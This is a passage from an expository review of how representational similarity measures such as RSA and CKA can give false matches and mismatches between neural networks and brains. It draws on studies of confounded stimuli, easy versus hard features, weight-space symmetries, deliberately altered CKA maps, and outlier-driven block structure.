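The effect was weaker in Study 4 than in the other studies. The interaction between pixel layout and pixel presence had a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.66 in Study 2, 0.85 in Study 3 and 0.23 in Study 4. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Study 4 had no negatively correlated layouts and used individual images where Study 3 used category averages. Still, the most realistic placement of the cue gave the smallest effect. Study 4 also shares a weakness with the macaque comparison, since the human participants never saw the pixels.

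A short calculation shows why a hierarchy can have this effect. Take a set of images that is half animate and half inanimate, and two features, such as texture and outline. Suppose that for each feature, pairs of images on opposite sides of the divide are on average d further apart than pairs on the same side. All other variation in the distances has standard deviation s and is unrelated between the two features. About half of all pairs straddle the divide, so the divide contributes a variance of d²/4 to each feature's distances, and this is the only part they have in common. The correlation between the two sets of distances is then

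r = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + s²) = d² / (d² + 4s²)

| Size of the divide (d) | Correlation between the two features' distances |
| --- | --- |
| s | 0.20 |
| 2s | 0.50 |
| 4s | 0.80 |

A single broad division, such as animate versus inanimate, can produce a high RSA score between a system that uses texture and one that uses outlines, even if their representations have nothing else in common. Finer divisions, such as faces versus bodies, would add to the correlation if both texture and outline also distinguished them. The score still reflects a real similarity, because both systems separate animate from inanimate things, though by different features.

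Study 4 therefore makes the argument much more plausible, but the cue is still artificial because the researchers made the pixels follow the hierarchy exactly. How closely texture or colour follows the hierarchy in real photographs (the ratio of d to s in the calculation) has to be measured.

### Confounds that nobody planted

Some evidence comes from images without any added cue. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that when a stimulus set spans many categories, the differences between categories dominate CKA, so the score mostly reflects that both models can do the task. Testing the models only on dog breeds removes those differences, which amounts to setting d to zero, and exposes disagreements that the broader image set had hidden. The paper also reports that the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA scores. It suggests that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic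 representations and rely on the category signal that any competent classifier produces. The paper supports the reasoning behind Study 4, but it doesn't identify two different features that mimic each other.

Scores also change between natural image sets, as the modulation effect would predict. Bowers describes a 2021 fMRI study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that compared networks with human visual cortex on new images, including some of unfamiliar objects. The correspondence was much weaker than in earlier work. RSA scores were high only for familiar objects, and only between the networks' early layers and early visual cortex. Confounds in the earlier image sets could explain the drop, but so could a real similarity that holds only for familiar objects.

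The most direct test is in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024), which uses the same macaque data as Study 3. The original experimenters had pasted each object onto random backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers used Brain-Score's method, which fits a linear regression from a network's activity to the recorded neurons and scores how much of the neural response it predicts on new images. For 168 pairs of test images, they compared the score when the network received the image the macaque had seen with the score when it received the same object from the same viewpoint on a different background. Changing the background cut the score by more than half for the four networks tested.

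A large part of the score therefore came from something other than the objects, although Brain-Score presents it as a measure of object recognition. But the result is not a false match in the sense of Study 2, because the network and the macaque cortex most likely both encoded the background, a feature the benchmark was not meant to measure. The backgrounds were random, so background features could help to predict the neurons only if the neurons responded to the background. The method was also regression, not RSA.

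Bowers reports unpublished work in which regression scores also rose sharply when the planted patches from Study 3 were present, regardless of their layout. This fits how the methods work, since regression can use any signal that distinguishes the categories, while RSA also requires the distances between categories to match. An arbitrary cue is therefore less likely to inflate RSA scores, although a cue that follows the category hierarchy can still do so.

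### How much the studies establish

Dujmović and colleagues state that their results do not show whether second-order confounds are present in existing datasets or responsible for published scores. Testing this would require identifying the confounding feature, removing it and checking whether the score falls. They consider this very difficult for photographs, which contain millions of features in countless combinations.

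The group has not always been this cautious. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, called the mimic and modulation effects "ubiquitous in current research". The 2023 version dropped that phrase from its abstract and says that such effects could explain the contradictory findings, but its discussion of Study 4 still calls mistaken inferences from RSA "not just possible but also probable". A shorter workshop version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), says the confounds "likely exist" in current and past datasets. The four studies support "plausible" better than "probable", since none measured how often natural features mimic one another.

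The early version also overstated how useful RSA is for rejecting models. It suggested that any model with the right mechanism must have the right similarity structure, so RSA can reject models even if it can't select them. But redundant units alone can produce a mismatch in a model that has the right mechanism.

The usual statistical precautions don't remove the problem. Cross-validation, which tests a result on images held out from the original analysis, doesn't expose a confound that is also present in the held-out images, as the pixel was in these experiments. Researchers can regress out a confound or balance it across categories only if they know what it is. Changing the distance measure doesn't help in general, because the confound is in the stimuli. A natural second-order confound would be as hard to detect by these methods as the pixel, and harder to discover by accident, since nobody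 would know to test the network without it.

Another objection is that better training would stop networks from learning these shortcuts. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues respond to one such proposal, which first trains a low-capacity network to find images that are suspiciously easy to classify, then gives those images less weight when training the full network. They argue that this would fail when most of the images contain the shortcut, and that some shortcuts may be too complex for a low-capacity network to find. In the four studies, every training image for the pixel networks contained the shortcut. Even a network that learned no shortcuts could still encode a legitimate feature, such as texture, that has the same geometry as shape.

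*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a reply from RSA's developers. Its last author, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, is one of the three people who introduced the method. The paper is a commentary on the article by Bowers, which had presented the macaque result as part of a broader attack on neural networks as models of human vision. Golan and colleagues don't discuss the pixel experiments, but they accept that studies with large numbers of natural images "risk inconclusive results" because they are not designed to distinguish between possible mechanisms. They reject a choice between those studies and controlled experiments, which they argue address precise questions but depend on the experimenter's theory and may miss the difficulty of seeing under realistic conditions. They conclude that a good model should account for both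 kinds of data.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues complain that hardly any of the commentators discussed confounds, and say that Golan and colleagues failed to address their concerns. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a network's representation of texture may be predicting the cortex's representation of shape. That would be a natural version of the mimic effect, but this is still a conjecture. Networks that classify mainly by texture may also encode shape to some degree, in which case their similarity to the cortex would be partly genuine.

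## Networks trained to compute known features

In the comparisons with macaques and people, nobody knew exactly which features the brain used, so there was no correct score to check RSA against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training every network themselves. They choose the features each network must output, confirm that it outputs them correctly on new inputs, and compute the similarity scores. They can also make the features vary independently in the test inputs, which rules out a second-order confound between them. The scores can still be misleading, mainly because networks represent some features much more strongly than others.

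### Shape, texture and colour

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) began this line of work with 100,000 synthetic images. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and every combination is equally common. Hermann and Lampinen trained separate networks to classify the images by shape, texture or colour, using two standard image-recognition designs (AlexNet and ResNet-50), and compared the networks with RSA.

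RSA got the broad ordering right. Pairs of networks trained on the same task scored higher than pairs trained on different tasks, and network design affected the scores much less than the task did. The size of the scores is harder to interpret. Pairs of texture networks averaged 0.408 and pairs of shape networks 0.624, but pairs of untrained networks averaged 0.619. A score of about 0.6 could therefore mean that both networks had learned shape or that neither had learned anything. Networks trained on one task even scored higher when compared with untrained networks than when compared with networks trained on another task.

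Some features are also easier to decode from untrained networks than others. A linear classifier could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture less accurately but still above chance. When either of two features was enough to identify the label, the trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each could be decoded before training.

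### An easy feature and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen ran a second set of experiments on strings of 32 ones and zeros, where "easy" and "hard" can be defined precisely. A single linear layer can compute the easy feature but not the hard one, which is whether exactly one of two particular bits is a 1. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". When a label depended on both features, the networks sometimes relied more on the easy one even when it matched the label less often, for example 80% of the time compared with 90% for the hard one.

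They also trained networks to report both features through separate outputs. RSA scored these networks as very similar to networks that had learned to use the easy feature, even though they also computed the hard one. CKA gave much the same pattern, as did RSA with a different distance measure.

In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues studied where this resemblance comes from. Their basic experiment has four steps:

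1. Generate strings of random bits. One bit, A, is the easy feature. Four other bits, W, X, Y and Z, determine the hard feature, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the parity of the four bits, or (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. The remaining bits are noise.
2. Train a small network with four hidden layers to report both features through separate outputs, until it gets both right on every test string.
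3. Record the activity of the 64 units in the last hidden layer, known as the penultimate layer because only the outputs come after it.
4. Measure each feature's variance share in that layer, using the regression measure described earlier.

Parity is hard because changing any one of the four bits changes the answer. Knowing three of them gives no information about it at all. By the penultimate layer, however, the network has already done this work, and both features are one linear step from the output. (In the main runs the easy bit appeared in four input positions, to match the number of bits that determine the hard feature. A single copy gave similar results.)

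In *Representation biases*, a later article on what these experiments mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%. The two classifiers in the earlier example had the same proportions, and their CKA was 0.99 even though their small components differed.

The network relies on the hard feature despite that feature's small share. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by changing the activity directly. For each feature, they took the difference between the activity patterns for 1 and for 0, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about the easy feature on every test string and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Moving it along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, and a smaller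 change was enough. The network's answers about the hard feature, parity, therefore depend entirely on a part of its activity that barely affects the distances between inputs.

Simplifying the network's activity removes the hard feature first. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

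### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The easy feature explains more of the representation's variance partly because the network learns it almost at once, before the hard feature has any influence on the representation. The variance it explains keeps growing long after the network's accuracy on it reaches 100%, especially while the network is learning parity. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

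A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different geometries. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two small circuits for XOR, each with two hidden units that output 1 or 0. In the first circuit, one unit detects whether both input bits are 1 (AND) and the other detects whether at least one is (OR). In the second, each unit detects one of the two input combinations for which XOR is 1.

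| Input bits | Circuit 1: AND unit | Circuit 1: OR unit | Circuit 2: "only the first bit" unit | Circuit 2: "only the second bit" unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first circuit subtracts AND from OR, and the second adds its two units. They give the same output for every input, but the first represents 01 and 10 identically and places 00 and 11 furthest apart, while the second represents 00 and 11 identically and places 01 and 10 furthest apart. The other four pairs are equally far apart in both circuits. With squared Euclidean distances, the RSA score is −1, the lowest possible. Linear CKA is 0.20.

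This is a false mismatch between two systems that compute the same thing. Copying a single bit leaves no comparable choice of representation, because all the simple ones are equivalent up to a linear transformation. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that large networks computing XOR still have similarity scores above zero because a wide layer will contain some units of both kinds.

Because a network can encode the hard feature in several ways, a regression on the final answer can also miss variance that serves that feature. To include this variance, Lampinen and colleagues gave each possible pattern of the relevant bits its own label, 16 labels for four bits, and measured how much variance the full set of labels explained. Any function of those four bits, including every intermediate step towards parity, is linear in these labels. By this measure, the gap between the two features remained large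 when they were trained together. It disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. Learning order and the variety of encodings together therefore account for the gap in these small networks.

Variance share also depends on properties other than difficulty. A feature present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks computed both perfectly. In transformers, the design behind most language models, features that came earlier in the output tended to have larger shares.

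An exception occurred when networks were trained with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, and moderate rates of dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. These networks slightly favoured the hard feature, but only at the very end of training. Before that, the easy feature still dominated for a long period in which the networks already handled the hard one well.

### RSA between networks with known tasks

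Lampinen and colleagues then trained many networks to report different pairs of features and compared them with RSA. The scores didn't rank pairs of networks by how many features they had in common, as scores that tracked computation would. Two networks computing parity features could resemble each other less than either resembled a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine distance or rank correlation did not change the overall pattern.

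The 2025 article describes two comparisons from this work. In the first, networks that compute both an easy and a hard feature look very similar to networks that compute only the easy one, and very different from networks that compute only the hard one. The networks trained only on the hard task don't look particularly similar even to one another. In the second, networks learn either several easy tasks or several hard tasks that use the same input bits. The hard-task networks look less similar to one another than to the easy-task networks.

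The two-feature and easy-only networks both compute the easy feature, and Lampinen and colleagues attribute their high similarity score to this shared computation. The score is therefore not a false match like the one seen with the planted pixels. It would still mislead someone who took it to mean that the networks do the same things overall, because the two-feature network also computes a second feature, which the easy-only network does not compute at all. The low scores between networks trained on the same hard tasks are false mismatches, and the XOR circuits show how they can arise.

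Giving every direction of activity equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not fix the scores. In the basic experiment, 64 units feed two yes-or-no outputs, so the outputs depend on at most two directions of activity. The other 62 or more have no effect on the outputs, so the measure would mostly compare noise. To count only the directions that matter, researchers would need to know what the network computes, which is what they usually hope to learn from the comparison.

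These networks are small and their tasks are artificial. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, in which Fel and colleagues also found that networks tend to learn simpler features earlier. Simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. Variance may therefore be a better guide to importance in ordinary image classifiers than in networks that must report an easy and a hard feature equally well.

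### Colour in one design, shape in another

The easy feature doesn't always dominate in vision. In the 2024 experiments, each image showed one object, and networks had to report its colour, texture and shape. Colour was the easiest, since any pixel of the object reveals it, and shape took the longest to learn. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected from the earlier results. ResNets, which have "residual" connections that add a layer's input to its output, represented shape much more strongly than the other two features.

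Shape came to dominate the ResNets' representations even though they did not learn it first, and colour briefly dominated before it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour features that require combining information from a large area, as shape does. Adding such connections to the networks that computed parity made little difference, so any effect seems to depend on the kind of input.

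Changing the task reversed the preference. In another experiment, each image contained three objects. The network reported the properties of one and whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. Here both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Follow-up tests on ResNets examined two differences between the tasks:

| Task for the ResNet | Feature with the larger variance share |
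| --- | --- |
| One object, ten possible answers per feature | Shape, strongly |
| One object, two possible answers per feature | Shape, less strongly |
| Same two-answer task, with two irrelevant objects added | Colour and texture |

The irrelevant objects seem to have made the larger difference. The preferences also varied by layer. In the single-object task, they were strongest at the final pooling layer, which summarises information from across the image, and weaker at the penultimate layer.

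A plain convolutional network and a ResNet can give the same correct answers about colour, texture and shape even when colour dominates the geometry of one and shape dominates the geometry of the other. A low RSA score between them would then be a false mismatch. Lampinen and colleagues did not report RSA scores for these networks, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect would also be hard to correct for, because the dominant feature depends on the network's design, the number of possible answers and what else is in the image.

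### Noise ceilings between individuals

The results for the hard tasks matter for how neuroscientists decide whether a model is good enough. Recordings are noisy and people's brains differ, so no model can be expected to match a brain perfectly. Researchers therefore often estimate a noise ceiling by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. A model that predicts people's brain activity as well as they predict one another's has reached the ceiling and seems to have nothing left to explain.

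Lampinen and colleagues argue that a noise ceiling based on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's can be wrong if individuals compute the same feature in incompatible ways. Suppose two people's brains computed XOR with different circuits. Neither would predict the other well, and the researcher would attribute the shortfall to noise, although it came from a computation both brains perform. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing XOR.

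Suppose we treat the networks trained on several hard tasks as the individuals, so the ceiling is the similarity among them. The networks trained on easy tasks are more similar to the individuals than the individuals are to each other, so they would pass the test. But the easy-task networks' representations do not solve the hard tasks, which all the individuals can solve.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in a way that would make this possible. The article cites work by Tuckute and colleagues on brain activity during language comprehension, which found that people shared a few dimensions, but most of the explainable variance within each person lay outside them. This doesn't show that the unshared part contains computations that everyone performs, because that part could equally reflect personal associations or differences that don't affect comprehension.

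High similarity scores between individuals should be interpreted with the same caution. Two people's representations could match closely because they agree on the few features that dominate the geometry, even if they differ on many others.

### The same function with almost any geometry

The XOR circuits are one example of a function with more than one geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of possibilities for a simple class of networks. A two-layer linear network computes

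ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer, W₂ holds the weights from there to the output, and ŷ is the output. The hidden representation is h = W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The Q and its inverse cancel, so the output is the same for every input, but the hidden representation is now Qh. RSA and CKA ignore this change if Q is a rotation, but not if Q stretches some directions more than others.

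Networks have further freedom if some of the input is irrelevant to the task, because they can carry the irrelevant information into the hidden layer and cancel it before it reaches the output. Braun and colleagues derive equations for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible, and divide the solutions into two broad kinds.

In "task-agnostic" solutions, the similarity table depends on the network's particular weights, and almost any table is possible. In one example, a network links items to their positions in a family tree of categories. In one optimal solution to this task, the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network still performs the task perfectly, but the geometry of its representations contains no sign of the tree.

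"Task-specific" solutions minimize certain quantities, such as the total size of the weights. In these solutions, the training data completely determine the table. Individual units can still differ between networks, but only by a rotation or reflection, which RSA and CKA ignore.

Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random through the set of optimal solutions and tracked their RSA scores. The scores fluctuated unpredictably for task-agnostic networks, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, but stayed constant for task-specific ones. Two task-specific networks with the same function could still score below perfect if one minimised the size of its weights and the other the size of its hidden activity, because each rule gives a different table.

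Networks with the same hidden representations can also compute different functions, as they did for Sweeney's two tasks, because changing only W₂ alters a network's output but not its hidden representations.

Geometries can also differ under much tighter restrictions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth consider four neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle doesn't change what the neurons can convey, because a linear readout can recover the stimulus perfectly at any angle. If the stimuli are the four compass points and the neurons prefer exactly those directions, each stimulus activates a single neuron and no two stimuli activate the same one. After a 45-degree rotation, each stimulus activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbouring stimulus. Linear CKA between the two versions is 0.82.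 The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so it would fail if, say, north had a special meaning.

### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them, as an extreme example of the separation between representation and computation. Someone who wants to add 3 and 5 on a computer they don't trust can send it both numbers in encrypted form. The computer operates on the encrypted numbers and returns a result that decrypts to 8, without having access to any of the three unencrypted numbers. Such schemes can perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypts to the corresponding result in the ordinary calculation.

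Two systems could therefore run the same algorithm step by step, one on plain data and the other on encrypted data. Encryption is meant to hide any simple relation between the data and their encrypted form, so the RSA score between them should be near zero. Nobody suggests that brains encrypt their activity, and the technique is too slow for many practical uses. The case proves only that systematic computation doesn't require representations that an observer can easily read.

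In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define similarity relative to the readouts an observer can use. Two representations may look different to an observer limited to linear readouts but be equivalent for one with more powerful methods. By this definition, the plain and encrypted data are equivalent for an observer who can decrypt and unrelated for everyone else.

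They also prove a result that seems to contradict Braun and colleagues. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they support every task that depends only on that input equally well. But two representations can support one task equally well without containing the same information, as the XOR circuits illustrate. Both circuits give the right answer, but only the first still distinguishes 00 from 11, and only the second distinguishes 01 from 10.

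The two papers are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega consider what an ideal readout could extract from a representation, while Braun and colleagues consider what a network's actual readout does with it. The guarantee also requires the representations to contain exactly the same information, which a high RSA or CKA score does not establish.

### Why trained networks often agree

Separately trained networks often have similar geometries, and so do networks and brains. This is surprising if a network can perform a task with almost any geometry. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The systems may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores whether or not they matter most. Or constraints, such as efficiency or the way learning proceeds, may push different systems towards the same representations.

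Braun and colleagues identify one such constraint by asking which pressures would force a linear network into a task-specific solution. Neither performing well on new data nor coping with noisy inputs is enough, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, the function the network computes. They therefore can't favour one hidden geometry over another that gives the same function.

Noise in the weights themselves does make a difference. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

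(‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F + c) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs, one per column, and c is a constant. The first term measures the size of the hidden activity, which multiplies any noise in the output weights. The second measures the size of the output weights, which multiply any noise in the hidden activity. A network that must tolerate unreliable weights therefore has to keep both small, and every solution that minimises their sum has the same similarity table. Brains have unreliable synapses, and common training methods penalise large weights, so both may experience some pressure of this sort. Braun and colleagues present this as a possible reason for similar representations, and warn against assuming it without evidence.

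The researchers found related behaviour in nonlinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Training from small initial weights produced task-specific representations without any special effort. They then altered the networks in ways that left the output unchanged, for instance by adding hidden units whose activity no later layer uses. Noise in the weights generally harmed the altered networks more than the originals. The elephant is therefore a poor guide to what training normally produces, but it shows that a network can perform well with such a geometry.

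The theory doesn't show what happens with hard features, because it covers linear networks, which can't compute parity or even XOR. The trained networks are better evidence for such features, and they seem to conflict with Yamins and Nayebi's argument that harder tasks make networks more alike. But the networks in the parity experiments have 64 penultimate units for two yes-or-no answers, so they are far from the minimal networks in Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. Four-bit parity also isn't hard by their measure, because a large network needs very few of its units to compute it.

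## Changing the score without changing what a network does

Braun and colleagues gave a linear network an elephant-shaped representation by choosing its weights for that purpose. Something similar is possible in ordinary image classifiers. Davari and colleagues show that moving some of the points in one layer can bring CKA close to zero without making the classes harder to separate. They also show that retraining can give a network almost any pattern of CKA scores between its layers, with little loss of accuracy.

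### Moving part of the data

Take one layer's representations of n inputs, centred as usual. Leave a subset S of the points where it is, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. The next layer can ignore the move if its weights are perpendicular to that direction, in which case the network's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues prove that as c grows, linear CKA between the original points and the altered ones tends to

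ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/A · √D

The terms are:

- ρ is the share of points that stay in place. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 if half of them stay, and tiny if very few do.
- m is the average position of the points in S, measured from the centre of the data, and A is the average squared distance of all the points from that centre. The ratio ‖m‖²/A is small if the points in S surround the centre, and larger if they lie off to one side.
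- D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of principal component i. It equals 25 if 25 components share the variance equally, and 1 if a single component holds all of it.

As the moved points get farther from the rest, the gap between the two groups eventually outweighs every other difference, and the altered representation's similarity table shows only which points moved. The CKA between the original and altered representations therefore approaches the CKA between the original and that yes-or-no property, which is usually low because the two have little in common.

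The most extreme case leaves one point in place and moves all the rest. Because CKA centres the data, this is equivalent to moving the one point in the opposite direction, which makes it an outlier. Suppose there are 10,000 points, the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, and D is 25. The limit is then

(1/9,999) × 1 × √25 ≈ 0.0005

The other 9,999 points have exactly the same arrangement in both versions, yet CKA is almost 0.

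An outlier has to be very far away to do this. The table shows how far a randomly chosen group of points must move, in a direction in which the data did not previously vary, to bring CKA down to about 0.7. It assumes D is 25 and gives distances as multiples of the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre.

| Share of points moved | Distance needed |
| --- | --- |
| Half | 0.9 |
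| 10% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.5 |
| One in 10,000 | 45 |

An outlier among 10,000 images must therefore move extremely far, but one among 100 needs to move only 4.5 times the typical distance. Neuroscience experiments often use about 100 stimuli.

RSA with Spearman correlation is much less vulnerable to outliers. One point among 10,000 appears in only 0.02% of the pairs, and however far it moves, those pairs can at most take the highest ranks. Moving half of the points does more damage because half of all pairs then move to the top of the ranking. If the split is unrelated to the original distances, the RSA score falls to 0.5.

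### From artificial points to a trained layer

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They scattered 10,000 points evenly through a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 through a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement. Versions of CKA with a radial-basis kernel also dropped, except one with a very narrow kernel. That version is sensitive only to each point's close neighbours and was less informative in other tests.

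The second test used a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier to them, which got about 91% right. They then moved the activations for all images of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, while the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much greater distances, as the table would suggest.

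This is a clear false mismatch if the question is whether the two versions separate the same classes. But the researchers made the shift by hand, so the test shows only that CKA would be misleading if training produced such a shift.

### Networks retrained to order

Researchers often summarise a network with a CKA map, a grid of the scores between every pair of its layers. In most networks, neighbouring layers score high and distant ones low. Davari and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network to match a CKA map they had chosen while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They adjusted the balance between these two goals during training, giving the map less weight whenever accuracy fell too far.

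| Target | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

The results were similar with a radial-basis kernel, except that making all layers dissimilar reduced accuracy to 84.3%. The researchers also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

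The training target did not specify how the network should reach it. In the network whose layers had been made alike, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from all the others in the last hidden layer. Training had raised the scores through the kind of shift that the theorem describes.

Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so its behaviour may change even if its accuracy stays similar. Two networks can both be right 85% of the time while making different mistakes or relying on different features. Braun and colleagues set a stricter condition when they altered a network that recognised handwritten digits. They required the predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set, while they reshaped the network's hidden activity for 1,024 of those images until a plot of the activity showed two elephants.

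### Early layers of a network that has learned nothing

Davari and colleagues also report the opposite error. They compared three networks with the same design. The first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels, the second memorised random labels for the same images, and the third was untrained. CKA between the early layers of the first network and those of the other two was fairly high. However, the layers' filters, the small patterns that a convolutional network detects, were plainly different, and simple classifiers that used the layers' activity showed that the features were not equally useful.

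The scores are less surprising than they seem from the filters, because early layers stay close to the pixels and similarities among the photographs can raise CKA even between untrained networks. One of the three networks had learned no features, so the scores don't show that all three learned similar ones.

### Deleting most of a representation

A low-variance component can matter a great deal to a network while hardly affecting its similarity scores, as the networks trained on easy and hard features showed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation one can delete before a score registers the loss. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, and proceeded as follows:

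1. Record the activity of its last layer, which has 768 units, and train a linear classifier (a probe) to read off whether a sentence is positive or negative. Its accuracy is 80%, where guessing would give 50%.
2. Delete the principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and compare what is left with the original.
3. Count the loss as detectable once the two differ by more than two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

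The test covered CKA and two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the gap left after rotating one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each system, along which activity correlates best, and averages the correlations.

| Measure | Components deleted before the loss is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
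| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

By the time CKA detects a difference, the probe has lost more than half its advantage over guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on the image classifier ResNet-18 and reports an average threshold of 99% for CKA.

PWCCA does best in the table, but it is too sensitive to less important differences. When Ding and colleagues compared two copies of BERT trained from different starting points, PWCCA measured a greater distance between the two copies' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA matched corresponding layers well.

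The probe shows what information is available in the layer, but BERT may not use all of it. The result is therefore more about what the representation contains than how the network behaves.

### Raising the score directly

Trained networks can be similar in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a high score depends on. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by starting with random noise. They took recordings from monkeys in five experiments, generated a table of random numbers the same size as each recording, and adjusted the numbers step by step to increase their similarity score with the recording. During this process, they tested how well a classifier could read the experiment's variables from the numbers.

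In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to judge either their colour or their motion. A classifier could decode from the recorded neurons which of the two the monkey was meant to attend to. The researchers also optimised noise until its CKA with the recording was near 1, but the classifier never did as well on this noise as on the recording. The same was true of noise optimised for a high score on linear regression without safeguards against overfitting, and on some versions with them.

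The reason is again that CKA squares the variance of each component. Cloos and colleagues contrast it with a related measure, normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which uses the variances themselves. When noise of equal variance replaces one component of a dataset, the scores are:

CKA ≈ (sum of λᵢ² over the remaining components) / (sum of λᵢ² over all components)

NBS ≈ (sum of λᵢ over the remaining components) / (sum of λᵢ over all components)

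Suppose three components account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the variance, and noise replaces the smallest. CKA is about 0.89 and NBS is 0.80. The angular Procrustes score, which converts NBS into an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, is 0.59. All three scores come from the same loss, so 0.89 on one measure can't be compared with 0.59 on another.

No fixed value counts as a good score. Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic data to resemble neural recordings, and looked for the score at which the data carried nearly as much task information as the neurons. For a single recording, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one recording and 0.8 for another. In a further test on one recording, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

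A researcher who has only the score could not tell optimised noise from a trained network that performs the monkeys' task, even though the network must contain the relevant information somewhere and no one would propose the noise as a model of a monkey's brain.

### A few blue photographs

Training can also produce extreme points without anyone aiming for them. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that in very wide or deep networks, long runs of layers have nearly identical representations according to CKA. These runs appear as bright blocks on a CKA map. The layers in a block share one dominant principal component, and removing it makes the block much fainter.

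*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced that component to a small group of images. Most images had very small values on it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer ResNet, these images all had blue backgrounds, while in a second, trained from a different random initialization, they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, but a plain white image had much less effect.

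Removing the most extreme 10% of images from the comparison eliminated the block of near-perfect similarity between dozens of layers in all three networks tested. In one network, removing 1% was enough. The high similarity therefore came from a minority of the images, and from their backgrounds.

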